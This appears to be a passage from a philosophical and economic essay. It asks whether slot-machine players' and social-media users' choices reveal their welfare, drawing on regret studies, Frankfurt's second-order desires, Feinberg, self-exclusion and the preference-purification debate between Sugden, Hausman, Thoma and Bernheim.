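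Schüll's interviews are good evidence that absorption can matter more than winning, but they do not show how common this is. She concentrated on addicts and worked for a time in a treatment programme, where she was unlikely to meet contented players. Gambling disorder affects perhaps 1 to 2% of Americans, so most players probably do not resemble Mollie, although gamblers with the disorder may provide 30 to 60% of the revenue from machines.

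### Regretted sessions

Studies of phone use have an advantage over most gambling surveys because researchers can ask about a session soon after it happens, a method called experience sampling. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) followed 29 Android users for a week on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. They recorded which features people used, asked about regret and interviewed them afterwards.

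Regret varied between features of the same app. Posts from accounts people followed encouraged them to check repeatedly, even when there was little new to see. Recommendations next to a search box distracted people from what they had come to do, and short recommended videos kept them watching "just a bit more". Participants judged a session by what they had got from it and what else they could have done with the time.

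For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues used software that asked 17 people why they were opening an app, took screenshots every five seconds, and that evening had them rate how much they regretted each session. Across 3,946 sessions, people most regretted those they had begun with no particular goal. On social media, they most regretted looking at recommended posts and comments. One participant said she was less likely to regret Facebook when she was giving herself "a nice break" than when she was avoiding a task. When people opened social media to communicate, they ended up mainly doing something else over 60% of the time, but they regretted sessions that departed from their original intention only slightly more than those that didn't.

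*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 1,445 sessions from 21 people. Spending longer than intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as the length of the session did. In a model with both, the effect of length halved, while the effect of exceeding the intended time hardly changed. But participants reported their intentions after the session, in the same survey as their regret. Someone who feels bad about half an hour on Instagram may well decide that she had meant to stay for five minutes. This could be one reason why the mismatch with intentions matters more here than in Guo's study, which asked people about their intentions in advance.

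About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions by the same person, and 20% was between people. Some of the 80% must be noise in the ratings, but a flat discount would probably fit poorly even within one person's use of one app. Like the experiment with screen-time limits, these studies did not vary how unpredictable the feeds were, so people may regret recommended posts more because the posts are unpredictable, or just because they are less interesting than news from friends.

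### How far to trust the answers

Regret is also an imperfect measure of welfare. A gambler may regret a losing evening that she would have considered well spent if she had won on the last spin. A student may regret an hour of watching videos because he feels he should have been working, even though the rest did him good.

Embarrassment can distort answers in either direction. ACIL Allen note that people may be less open about embarrassing events with a human interviewer than on an internet form, so Tasmanian gamblers may have understated their problems. In their survey, 1.5% of adults said their own gambling had made their lives worse, and 2.4% said someone else's gambling had. Denial may explain some of the difference, though one gambler can also harm several people. Some phone users may instead report more regret than they feel, because complaining about one's screen time is respectable.

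Memory is less of a problem when people are asked soon afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues found no relation between regret and the delay before people answered, which was at most an hour, and Guo's participants had their own screenshots to remind them. It is much harder for a gambler to sum up how gambling has affected her whole life, and ACIL Allen suspect that some people ignore "inconvenient truths" when they do this.

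Rationalisation is harder to deal with, because someone who cannot stop playing has a motive to call it a hobby, and someone in treatment has a motive to blame the machine. Answers are most credible when they go against the speaker's likely bias, as when a gambler admits to a stranger that gambling has harmed her, or a phone user says that he spent an hour on videos and was glad he did.

The most useful questions for Ana would be short ones, asked before and after she plays. Before she starts, the site could ask how long she means to play and what she hopes to get from it. The next morning, it could ask whether she is glad she played. If she usually stops when she planned to and is glad the next day that she played, an observer has much less reason to discount those evenings than the ones that run until two in the morning.

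## Whether an engineered reward schedule takes away a person's agency

Critics of slot machines and social media feeds often claim that the design takes away users' ability to choose, as well as giving them poor value for their time and money. If they are right about choice, an observer would have a strong reason to discount what users choose, and doing so would be harder to call paternalistic because it would not override a real decision.

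Suppose that Ana and Ben each play 600 spins an evening and their account records look the same. Ana loves suspense, knows the odds and would be sorry to lose her taste for the game. Ben has been trying to stop for a year. Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a choice is a person's own, and a useful test should distinguish Ana's choice from Ben's.

### Wanting to want to play

The best-known test comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). It distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire to play, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Ben wants to play, but he also wants that desire not to move him. In a passage that Rostbøll quotes, Frankfurt writes that an unwilling addict can meaningfully describe what moves him as "a force other than his own". Ana is more like Frankfurt's willing addict. Texas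 A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that the willing addict would do whatever it took to get his desire for the drug back if a desire to abstain ever won out.

Frankfurt also describes the "wanton", who does not care which of his desires moves him. Many people who refresh a feed while waiting for a bus may be like this, at least about the feed. Their refreshing doesn't conflict with any view they hold about themselves, so Frankfurt's test gives no reason to discount it or to think they value it.

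Second-order desires can be unreliable too. Long, in *Theorising Gambling Self-Exclusion Agreements*, borrows an example from Jon Elster. A man wants cream cake, wishes he didn't like it because he wants to stay slim, and also wishes he were less vain. Perhaps he has that last wish only when there is cake in front of him. It is hard to say which of these desires should count as his own. Frankfurt argues that the questioning stops once someone identifies decisively with a desire, but Long doubts that many people are so undivided.

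An observer of Ben can avoid much of this difficulty by noting that he disapproves of his playing but continues. That conflict is enough to keep his spins from clearly showing what he values. The observer should still ask why a player approves or disapproves. Ben might want to stop only because his parents taught him that gambling is sinful, and Ana might approve of her play only because she thinks she breaks even.

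The observer should also ask at different times. *Autonomy, responsibility and the oscillation of preference* argues that addicts' desires are not irresistible, since ordinary incentives affect their behaviour, but that their preferences reverse regularly and predictably, which makes it hard for them to impose their will on their behaviour over time. Ben may sincerely say at nine in the evening that he is happy to be playing, but give a different answer at breakfast, whereas Ana would give the same answer both times.

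### Responding to reasons

Another test is whether people would act differently if they had a good reason to. Ana passes, because she would stop if her expected loss rose above €8. Ben may well pass too. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, point out that most addicts give up by their mid-thirties, often with very little help. Anaesthetists and airline pilots who will lose their jobs if they fail a random drug test are remarkably good at giving up, and smokers on a plane wait until it lands to smoke.

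These facts are strong evidence that addicts are not automatons, but weaker evidence of how much control they have on an ordinary evening. Suppose Ben stops for a month because his employer has threatened to sack him. The threat gives him a reason to stop, but it may also preoccupy him so much that he thinks about the game less and feels less drawn to it. If so, his success does not show that he could have resisted on a quiet evening with only a few euros at stake. Le Pelley, Watson and Wiers, in *Biased Choice and Incentive Salience*, emphasise that people need information about their options before they can choose, and that past experience shapes which information gets their attention. A cue may therefore influence a decision before a person starts weighing reasons.

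Holton and Berridge explain that some incentives work because people find it easier to resist when giving in has a definite, immediate downside, and harder when one more dose seems harmless. This is especially relevant to slot games. Each spin costs Ben one cent on average. He could be fully capable of resisting a large, immediate loss and still lose €6 an evening, because no particular spin seems worth resisting.

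This test has a more basic weakness as a way to estimate welfare. If Ana would stop at a higher price, that shows she has some control, but she may still be getting poor value at the current price.

### Strong appetites or detached cravings

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of desire an addict has. Julian Savulescu and Bennett Foddy defend what they call a liberal account. Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, argues that poor self-control and imprudence are features of the human condition, not diseases, and that people become addicted to gambling, sugar and the internet as well as to heroin. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, set out the three claims in the account:

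- We do not know whether addicts value anything more than satisfying their addictive desires.
- We do not know whether they act autonomously when they use drugs.
- Addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites.

Foddy and Savulescu note that sugar and gambling also change the brain, and that nobody calls eating sugar a brain disease. They distrust addicts' reports of helplessness because taking the drug for pleasure is the most shameful thing an addict can admit. Kennett and colleagues cite a psychiatrist who noticed that patients described their drug use to him as suffering but told each other how much they enjoyed it.

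On this account, Ben's play may be what he most wants, and his talk of stopping may be what he thinks other people want to hear. That is a fair warning against believing every expression of regret. But the first two claims are about what we don't know, and if we don't know what Ben values, we can't assume his spins show it.

Kennett and colleagues' interviews with 69 people with addictions also provide evidence against treating addiction as simple pleasure-seeking. Most said they valued the pleasures of the drug, but this did not mean they valued an addicted life. Many described less pleasure over time and growing resentment at what drug use did to the rest of their lives. One man said he loved using and would still be doing it if he could do so "successfully". The interviews show that people can admit to enjoying something and still want to be free of it, though these were drug users and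 gamblers may differ.

Holton and Berridge agree with the liberal account that addicts can resist their desires, but unlike that account, they think these desires can become insulated from a person's beliefs about what is good or even pleasant. Part of their evidence comes from experiments by Cindy Wyvell, in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar and, separately, that a certain sound meant free sugar. Amphetamine injected into the brain's dopamine system did not make the rats enjoy the sugar more or, in silence, press more. When the sound played, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than undrugged rats that heard the same sound. The effect started and stopped with the sound, so it is hard to explain by a change in how good the rats expected the sugar to be.

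Holton and Berridge suggest that animals adjust the strength of a desire with a simple averaging rule:

New desire = old desire + (latest value − old desire) / (number of samples so far, including the latest)

In their model, dopamine carries the correction. A drug boosts the dopamine signal directly, so the desire grows even if the drug isn't especially good. A cue can later turn that stored desire into a craving, and the person acts on it unless they make an effort not to.

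As far as Holton and Berridge know, gambling does not short-circuit the system in this way, so a gambler's desire must have started with something pleasant or otherwise rewarding. But it can last long after the pleasure has gone. Suppose Ana has played on 99 evenings, each worth €8 to her, when the game goes stale and each further evening is worth only €2. If her desire follows the averaging rule exactly, and she plays whenever it is at least as high as the €6 cost, she will play another 50 evenings. Someone who estimated the game's value by the same averaging would be just as slow to notice the change, but could stop at once if told that the game had become dull, whereas a cue-driven craving would not respond to that information.

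Holton and Berridge don't insist on the details of the rule, and probably nobody's desires follow it so neatly. Their general view still has a clear implication for discounting, because they think the process that forms desires malfunctions in drug addicts but not in gamblers, who are irrational mainly when they act against their own considered judgment. That description fits Ben but not Ana. The contrast between drugs and gambling may be less sharp than they suggest, though, since uncertain food rewards and repeated amphetamine had similar effects on rats' attraction to a lever.

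### Voluntary enough to leave alone

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg asked when the state may stop adults from harming themselves. He thought it objectionable to override a choice that is voluntary enough, and Long quotes his description of paternalism as "arrogant and demeaning". But if ignorance, coercion or a temporary disturbance has made a choice substantially involuntary, preventing the harm is not objectionable in the same way. It can also be acceptable to stop someone briefly to find out whether the choice is voluntary. The riskier the conduct and the harder the damage is to undo, the more voluntary Feinberg requires the choice to be.

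Ana's choice passes easily. Ben's probably passes too when he loses €6 he can afford, but not if he is about to cash in his life insurance at three in the morning to keep playing, as one of Schüll's interviewees did. *Addiction and autonomy* attributes the loss of autonomy in addiction to difficulty regulating emotion, so Ben's choices may be less voluntary on evenings when he plays because he is upset.

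However, being carried away is not enough to make a choice involuntary. Long notes that John Stuart Mill withheld full liberty from people "in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly. Ana plays partly to be excited and absorbed, just as people read thrillers for that experience. It matters more whether she chose that state when she could think about it, and whether she can leave it.

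Feinberg designed the standard to limit interference, so it is too lenient for estimating welfare. We can have good reason not to interfere when Ben loses €6 and still doubt that the evening was worth €6 to him.

### Asking a casino to refuse you

Many gamblers use self-exclusion, in which they ask an operator to refuse their business for a set period or indefinitely. British operators must comply. Long argues that if autonomy is procedural, self-exclusion cannot be justified as a way to protect gamblers without paternalism, even though the gambler makes the decision. Procedural autonomy depends on how people reach a choice, not on what they choose.

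Suppose Ben excludes himself on Monday and asks to play on Friday. The site must disregard one of his requests. Long considers several reasons for disregarding Friday's:

- **The earlier request always wins.** In that case, a site could also hold Ben to a promise never to exclude himself, perhaps hidden in its terms and conditions. Contracts of voluntary slavery would be binding too.
- **Ben is not competent to decide on Friday.** The site should then refuse him whether or not he asked it to, so Monday's request makes no difference.
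- **Monday's request expresses a higher-order preference.** The site's staff cannot know this. Ben may have excluded himself only because his wife threatened to leave, although he really wants to live as a gambler.
- **Ben said on Monday which request should win.** He can say the opposite on Friday.

Long concludes that self-exclusion must rest on a judgment that not gambling is better than gambling, at least for people who have excluded themselves.

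The argument is persuasive against a ban that Ben can never reverse, but less so against a short delay. A site could make every change of mind, whether towards gambling or away from it, take effect after, say, three days. A promise never to self-exclude would then lapse three days after Ben regretted it, and if he had excluded himself, he could return three days after asking if he still wanted to. This rule favours lasting preferences over brief ones, which is a value judgment, but it doesn't assume that gambling is bad. It would not justify exclusions that last for years.

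The argument also matters to observers who want to treat self-exclusion as a player's final judgment on gambling. In one study that Long cites, 26.3% of those who had excluded themselves did so because they were annoyed with a particular operator. Even when someone wants to stop, the later wish to play may be a change of mind rather than a failure of self-control, a possibility that the economist Robert Sugden takes seriously. An observer who isn't running a casino doesn't have to choose between the request to be excluded and the later request to play, and can treat both as evidence.

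### Feeds that learn from clicks

The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's distinction to recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what appears next in a feed. (He is not one of the economists who studied sports bettors.) He quotes a simplified formula for how a platform might rank posts:

Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected viewing time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

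Pr means the probability that the user will do something or that the post is of a certain kind. The formula penalises some bad content, but it has no term for whether users would like to want what they watch. Suppose someone watches a video for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it, or it may have caught her eye although she thinks such videos are a waste of time. She may have stopped scrolling because her husband was talking to her. In each case, a system that records only the twelve seconds will recommend more videos like it.

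Étienne Brown concludes that such systems frustrate second-order desires by design. He cites the experiment with screen-time limits, in which 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. But these systems are designed without regard to second-order desires rather than to frustrate them. A user who is glad that she likes short videos, for example, will get a feed that suits her.

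He also gives a reason not to rely only on what people already say they want. A BBC journalist realised she was bisexual partly because Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian themes. Similarly, someone might discover a taste for suspense only by playing a game she would never have asked for.

### Thrillers, roller coasters and slot machines

Novelists and ride designers create suspense as deliberately as slot-machine designers do, but few people think novels or rides take away anyone's agency. If slot machines do, the reason must be something other than deliberate design.

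An engineered reward schedule might take away a person's agency through concealment. Étienne Brown describes an account of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to serve the manipulator's ends. A thriller writer hides the ending, but readers know this and want it. A slot machine that celebrates a "win" smaller than the stake hides a loss that players would want to know about. This gives an observer a good reason to discount what players pursue, because they may misjudge what they are paying for. That reason doesn't apply to a player who understands the machine, though cues can attract attention even after people learn that they are uninformative.

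Whether a design exploits a weakness is a less useful criterion. People enjoy roller coasters because the rides exploit their tendency to feel afraid even when they know they are safe. The objection is stronger when a company looks for people at a bad moment. Étienne Brown cites a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people felt "stressed" or "useless", which could have helped advertisers target them. The designer is then relying on a state in which people choose badly, which also makes their choices less informative.

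A slot game can continue indefinitely, unlike a thriller or a roller coaster ride. The lack of a stopping point doesn't remove a player's agency, since people also knit or play online chess for hours without one. But it does make continued play weaker evidence of what the player wants. Someone who gets off a roller coaster and queues for 40 minutes to ride again has made a new decision away from the excitement. Ana may have made only one such decision across her 600 spins, when she opened the game.

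Profit from unwanted use also affects which designs an operator chooses. A novelist usually earns the same from a reader who stays up until dawn as from one who reads a chapter a night, but a slot operator earns more from every extra spin, including spins players regret. Suppose an operator tests two changes to Ana's game. One makes the evening €1 more enjoyable, and the other adds €2 to the pull of its cues. Her limit rises to €9 with the first and €10 with the second, so an operator who keeps whichever change increases spending more will choose the second, even if nobody there intends to exploit her.

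An accidental pull would be just as bad for Ana, but the designer's purpose is a clue to how strong the pull is likely to be. An observer should be more suspicious of a game that a company has repeatedly adjusted to increase spending than of one that its makers adjusted to please players.

Regulators and courts have also focused on particular designs and their harms. In 2025, the British government limited stakes on online slot games to £5 a spin, and to £2 for adults under 25. The European Commission preliminarily found in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, broke the EU's Digital Services Act. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. None of these decisions depended on showing that users in general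 had lost the ability to choose, and Ana could still play at €0.10 a spin under the British limits. These decisions are better evidence of which designs can harm vulnerable people than of how to interpret an ordinary adult's choices.

### Whose choices to discount

Frankfurt's test gives the best support for discounting, and it applies to people like Ben, who have a lasting and informed wish not to be moved by the desire to play. Holton and Berridge explain how such a desire could persist against a person's judgment. The discount should still cover only the play that Ben objects to.

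Neither Frankfurt's test nor Feinberg's supports discounting the choices of someone who enjoys suspense, knows the odds, and is still glad of the hobby the next morning. If players misunderstand the game, an observer should correct for the misunderstanding but need not question their self-control. Some people have never thought about whether they want to keep refreshing a feed, and the observer has to ask them or remain uncertain.

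Knowing that people respond to reasons doesn't help much with any of these groups, because people can respond to incentives and still overvalue what they are pursuing. Knowing that someone designed the schedule doesn't help much either. People can also move between groups. If Ana stopped enjoying the game but kept playing out of an old craving, her spins would look the same for weeks, so an observer who had already established that she loved suspense would need to ask her again.

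## Whether there is a true preference behind the choice

How much Ana values playing may depend on when she is asked. At breakfast she might accept an expected loss of up to €5 for the evening, but with the game open in front of her she might accept up to €8. An economist who wants a single figure has to decide which answer to believe. Many economists look for the preference she would have if she made no errors, but the objection to discounting includes the claim that no such preference exists.

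### Preference purification

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification. It tries to remove errors of information, attention, reasoning and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe it as the common method of behavioural welfare economics, which tries to measure welfare from choices while treating some choices as mistakes. Its best-known advocates are Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. They want to steer people towards choices that are better by those people's own standards, so they need to know what those standards are when choices don't reveal them.

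Sometimes the true preference is easy to identify. Energy companies may sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and people who find the tariffs confusing often fail to buy the cheapest. We can safely assume they would rather pay less.

Other cases have no such objective ranking. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, the median value placed on a coffee mug was $3.12 among students who chose between the mug and various sums of money, and $7.12 among students who were given the mug and then decided whether to sell it. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money. The gap seems irrational, but we cannot tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. The same difficulty arises with Ana's €5 and €8.

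### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification depends on an assumption that its advocates have never justified. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Purification gives a definite measure of welfare only if the preferences that remain after we remove the errors are consistent and do not change with irrelevant circumstances.
2. No known psychological process produces such preferences. Psychologists can explain why people choose whatever a shop displays prominently by explaining what attracts their attention, and the explanation is the same whichever product is in front. It does not improve if we call one pattern of attention correct.
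3. Purification therefore assumes an inner rational agent, a consistent chooser inside each person, whose wishes reach the outside world through a faulty psychological shell.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, object that economists proceed as if people had a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, without describing the reasoning that would produce those preferences. They explain that nobody literally believes in a little economist inside the head.

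Infante and colleagues point out that fast, automatic thinking is older in evolutionary terms than slow, reflective thinking, which seems to have developed to help the automatic processes with difficult problems. So there is no obvious reason why reflection should have a complete set of preferences of its own, as it would need to if it were the inner agent and automatic thinking were the shell.

Their main thought experiment concerns Joe, who chooses cake when a cafeteria displays the cake prominently and fruit when it displays the fruit prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, and all available information. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But facts and logic may not settle how to weigh enjoyment against health. If they don't, and he feels drawn to whichever food is displayed prominently,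 he makes no error of reasoning by taking it, so perfect reasoning would not remove Joe's inconsistency.

We can give Ana the same powers. She now knows that the game keeps 10% of her stakes and that she is almost certain to lose money over a year of evenings, and she can close the game whenever she decides to. She may still play, because she can enjoy the suspense while knowing the odds, and self-control does not require her to prefer money to excitement. An observer who expects purification to remove her taste for gambling is assuming that a rational person would not enjoy it.

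The perfected Ana might still say €5 at breakfast and €8 in the evening. Suspense is more vivid to her when the game is open, and money when she is looking at her bank balance, and reasoning may not tell her how to balance them. Even if a rational person must pick one figure and keep to it, if she picks it arbitrarily, we have no way to discover which figure it would be and no reason to say that the real Ana had preferred it all along.

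This helps the objection to discounting less than it might seem, because Ana's €8 would not reveal a true preference either. Someone who defers to the evening figure over the breakfast figure has also chosen between them without a good reason.

### Replies that start from what people care about

Hausman denies that purification needs an inner agent. He thinks preferences are often good evidence of what makes a life go well, but that satisfying them is not itself what makes it go well. He discusses a Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can tell from this that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, without imagining an inner Joe who weighs everything correctly.

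Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to Joe's story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that one can stick to resolutions too rigidly. In the cafeteria he decides that this is a moment for spontaneity, but later, in front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. If he had left most of his money at home and could only afford fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria instead. To call the cake a mistake, we have to decide that Joe's judgment at the mirror reflects his true preference. We could ask him which judgment represents him best, but his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

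This is a strong reason not to treat morning regret as the final judgment on gambling, but a weaker objection to Hausman's idea that preferences are evidence, because evidence can be mixed. If Ben feels regret about playing when he is at breakfast, at work and on the bus, and approves of it only when the game is open, an observer can reasonably give more weight to the view he holds in many situations. That is a judgment about how to use evidence, and it doesn't require imagining a Ben who always reasons correctly.

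Another possible defence of purification considers only whether a person's attitudes are consistent with each other, not how the person formed them. Suppose Ben intends to save €1,000 by the summer, believes that he can do so only if he stops playing, and intends to keep playing. Because these attitudes conflict, we could define his purified preferences as those he would have if his attitudes were made consistent with as little change as possible. This definition doesn't assume a hidden reasoner inside him. But Ben could become consistent by giving up either the game or the savings goal. Each requires only one change, so an observer needs other evidence to choose between them. If Ana has budgeted for her losses, she has no such conflict, and this method leaves her choices as they are.

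In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) accepts much of the critique and presents it as a dilemma. If purified preferences are mental states people already have, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own current judgment, which is hard to believe. If they are only what people would want in ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what people care about now. For example, a person who knew everything might not want to read, but that does not tell us whether a curious person should have a library card.

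Thoma proposes starting from people's current desires about the features of their options, such as the price, taste and healthiness of a snack. A choice is mistaken if sound reasoning from those desires would have led to a different one. Such reasoning often permits several answers, and then the economist should accept that it is undetermined which option is better for the person. Ana's relevant desires might be for suspense, money and a good night's sleep, and it may be undetermined whether an evening that costs €6 is good for her.

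Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, answers that the starting point is no more stable than the preferences, because what matters to people can depend on momentary cues as much as what they buy does. He cites Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing in life matters as much as we think it does while we are thinking about it. With the reels in front of her, Ana may care more about suspense itself, rather than just reasoning differently from the same desires.

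Sugden's answer is convincing against anyone who wants one correct figure for Ana, but it is less damaging to Thoma, who does not promise one. If Ana's desires change between breakfast and evening, an observer can include both sets and end up with a range of figures.

### Choices that deserve deference

Bernheim and Rangel turned the idea of a range into a formal method in 2009. They describe each decision by its options and the circumstances of choosing, such as the time of day or the order of a menu. These circumstances affect the choice but supposedly not the person's welfare. The economist first removes any choices that do not deserve deference. In the remaining choices, option x counts as unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Where those choices conflict, the economist leaves open which option is better.

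Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the circumstances. Owning it is therefore worth between $3 and $5 to her. By the same reasoning, Ana's evening would be worth between €5 and €8 to her. All her choices would imply that the evening was good for her if it cost €4 and bad for her if it cost €9. Because it actually cost €6, her choices don't establish whether it was good or bad for her.

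The method does not assume that Ana has a true preference. Bernheim regards true preferences as fictions. He thinks people have many separate experiences at once, such as worry about money, pleasure in a glass of wine and the itch of a mosquito bite, and combine them into an overall judgment only when they have to choose or answer a question. They may combine the same experiences differently on different occasions.

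Nevertheless, he thinks economists can identify some choices as mistakes. He distinguishes direct judgments, about what people want for its own sake, from indirect judgments, about what will get it for them. Behavioural economists have found plenty of errors in the second kind, he argues, but have never shown that anyone likes something too much. To disregard a choice, an economist has to show two things:

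- The person misunderstood the options or what they would lead to, given the information they had. This is a characterisation error.
- The person would have chosen another available option in a situation without that misunderstanding.

American tourists in London sometimes look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. We can call this a mistake without a theory of their deepest wishes, because they thought the road was clear and they don't step out when they see a bus.

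Under Bernheim's test, regret alone doesn't establish that a choice was a mistake. If Ana says the next morning, "I wish I hadn't played," she may only be judging the evening differently. But if she says, "I thought the game paid back everything people put in, and I wouldn't have played otherwise," she has identified both her misunderstanding and the choice she would have made without it.

Bernheim also offers a test of claims about hidden preferences. Suppose an economist says that a man who never orders salad really prefers it, but that habit always stops him. If no circumstances would lead the man to order a salad, Bernheim would not believe the economist. Similarly, an observer who attributes most of Ana's €8 to the pull of the game should be able to describe conditions under which she would pay less. If she would still pay €8 at breakfast, with the sound off and the odds in front of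 her, the observer has little basis for the claim.

Applying the method to gambling is complicated because economists must decide which circumstances matter to the person in their own right. Bernheim usually advises assuming that people care only about what they get, not about the experience of choosing. That assumption is reasonable for choosing lunch, but much of what Ana pays for is the suspense after each spin. If economists treated the reels as a mere circumstance, they would leave that suspense out when valuing her evening. Bernheim allows economists to ask people which parts of an experience they care about, and they would have to do so for gambling.

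### Bettors who are wrong about the cost

The American sports bettors who expected to break even, but lost 7.5 cents per dollar, pass the first part of Bernheim's test for a mistake, but many may not pass the second. Suppose a football supporter bets €20 on a match, expects to break even, and would pay up to €1 for the excitement the bet adds. At the average rate of loss, the bet costs him €1.50. He would not have placed it if he had understood the cost, so an observer can disregard his choice. If the excitement is worth €2 to him, he has made the same factual error but would have placed the bet anyway. The observer should then correct the supporter's estimate of the cost and leave his choice alone.

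False beliefs about patterns can be harder to separate from tastes. Bernheim discusses a man who will pay less for a bet on heads after several heads in a row, because he thinks tails is due. An economist could offer him the same bets but give the two sides of the coin new names each round, without telling him which is which. He could no longer use earlier results to predict the next one, so his choices would show how much he values an even chance without the fallacy. Similarly, a player who raises her stakes because she thinks a slot machine is due could make some of her choices without seeing the recent spins.

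Sugden objects that even Bernheim's method can bring back the assumption of an inner rational agent. He accepts that some errors are straightforward, as when a woman picks a box of pears because she misremembers it as containing bananas. His harder case is an experiment on compound interest that Bernheim helped run. An investment of $10 that earns 6% a day for 15 days pays about $24. People who do not understand compound interest may value it differently from a plain promise of $24 in 15 days, and Bernheim treats their valuation of the plain promise as correct.

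Sugden replies that a final sum and a rate of return are two ways of describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. We can say that someone got the cash flow wrong and the rest right only if we assume that she first worked out the cash flow and then applied her own attitude to waiting. Most people untrained in finance probably don't do this. Sugden thinks economists are treating ignorance of their own mathematics as if it were a mistake in everyday life.

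This has some force when a site describes Ana's game as returning 90% of stakes. She might react differently to "you will lose €6 tonight on average," and her failure to convert one into the other does not show what she believed. But the sports bettors stated a definite expectation about their own money, and an observer can see that it was wrong without reconstructing their reasoning.Likewise, describing Ana's average loss in euros has an advantage over giving the percentage, because she uses those units to decide when to stop.

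Sugden also thinks that a government should correct people's errors on their behalf only if they can recognise those errors as their own. Most people will admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they might welcome a regulator who makes companies highlight the important clauses. Sunstein defends fuel-economy rules because he thinks car buyers give too little attention to running costs, but Sugden doubts that the buyers would agree. Sports bettors who still expect to break even after seeing their losses may not accept that they are making an error either. That is a good objection to regulating them on their own behalf, but their expectations are still inaccurate, so someone who is only estimating how good the betting was for them can take the error into account.

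Thoma leaves a related worry open. If we defer to people's ends out of respect for their autonomy, even when we think those ends are bad for them, perhaps we should also defer to their mistaken choices of means. This is a serious point for an observer deciding whether to interfere. It matters less for a private estimate of welfare, because a bettor who wants to keep his money does not achieve that end by believing he has.

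### Players who know the odds

Some economists would also correct the choices of lottery players who have no false beliefs. Many people respond to small probabilities as if they were larger. The leading model of this, cumulative prospect theory, replaces each probability with a decision weight. Infante and colleagues examine a method that estimates a person's weights, replaces them with the true probabilities, and treats the result as what the person really prefers. For a lottery player, this would remove most of the jackpot's appeal.

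They test the idea on a well-known puzzle. Most people can imagine choosing $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also choose a 10% chance of $2,500,000 over an 11% chance of $500,000. Standard expected utility theory rules out this pair of choices. Prospect theory allows it if w(1.00) − w(0.99) is sufficiently larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10), meaning that moving from 99% to certainty feels more important than moving from 10% to 11%.

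But nobody in this example is misinformed. If we asked these people how likely they were to get nothing from the first gamble, they would repeat the 1% we had just told them. They seem to have false beliefs only when we describe their choices with the wrong theory. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected utility theory, made the same pair of choices and later changed one of them to fit his axioms. This shows that a person who accepts the theory can learn to follow it, but not that everyone else secretly wants to.

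The same goes for a woman who knows that her lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning and buys it because she enjoys imagining the win. An observer who calls the extra weight she gives that chance a bias must assume that she has an inner rational agent who obeys expected utility theory.

Even an informed player could be mistaken, because, as Bernheim points out, people can misjudge how an activity will make them feel just as they can misjudge what is in a box. Suppose Ana knows the odds but expects each evening of play to be an eight out of ten, rates it four the next morning, and never adjusts her expectations. If she also chose a film on evenings when she had just read her old ratings, her play would meet both parts of Bernheim's test. This is probably the best way to connect the research on "wanting" to his method, because it treats the gap between how strongly Ana is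 drawn to play and how much she enjoys it as an error she could recognise herself.

Bernheim also counts addicts' choices around drug cues as characterisation errors, because the cues lead the brain to overestimate the reward. But he calls the basis for this narrow and warns against applying it wherever people are impatient or inconsistent. To discount slot players' choices on this basis, an observer would need evidence that players expect more than they get. If Ana expects a four, gets a four and feels pulled to play anyway, she has not misunderstood anything, so the case for discounting her choice has to rest on self-control.

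### Wanting to stop while playing

The critics of purification make an exception for some failures of self-control. Sugden agrees with Thoma that it is usually implausible that people hold a preference at the moment they act against it, but both accept that this can happen when self-control fails. Infante and colleagues allow that a two-system model, such as Bernheim and Rangel's "hot" and "cold" modes, may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. They are more sceptical when economists use such models to explain ordinary inconsistency.

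The exception clearly applies to Ben on an evening when he keeps playing while telling himself to stop. He already wants to stop, so the observer does not have to invent a better version of him. The exception applies less clearly on evenings when he says he is happy to be playing and changes his mind at breakfast. On those evenings he is more like Joe, who has one view in the cafeteria and another at the mirror. The exception may not apply at all to someone deep in the "machine zone", who has stopped thinking about whether to continue.

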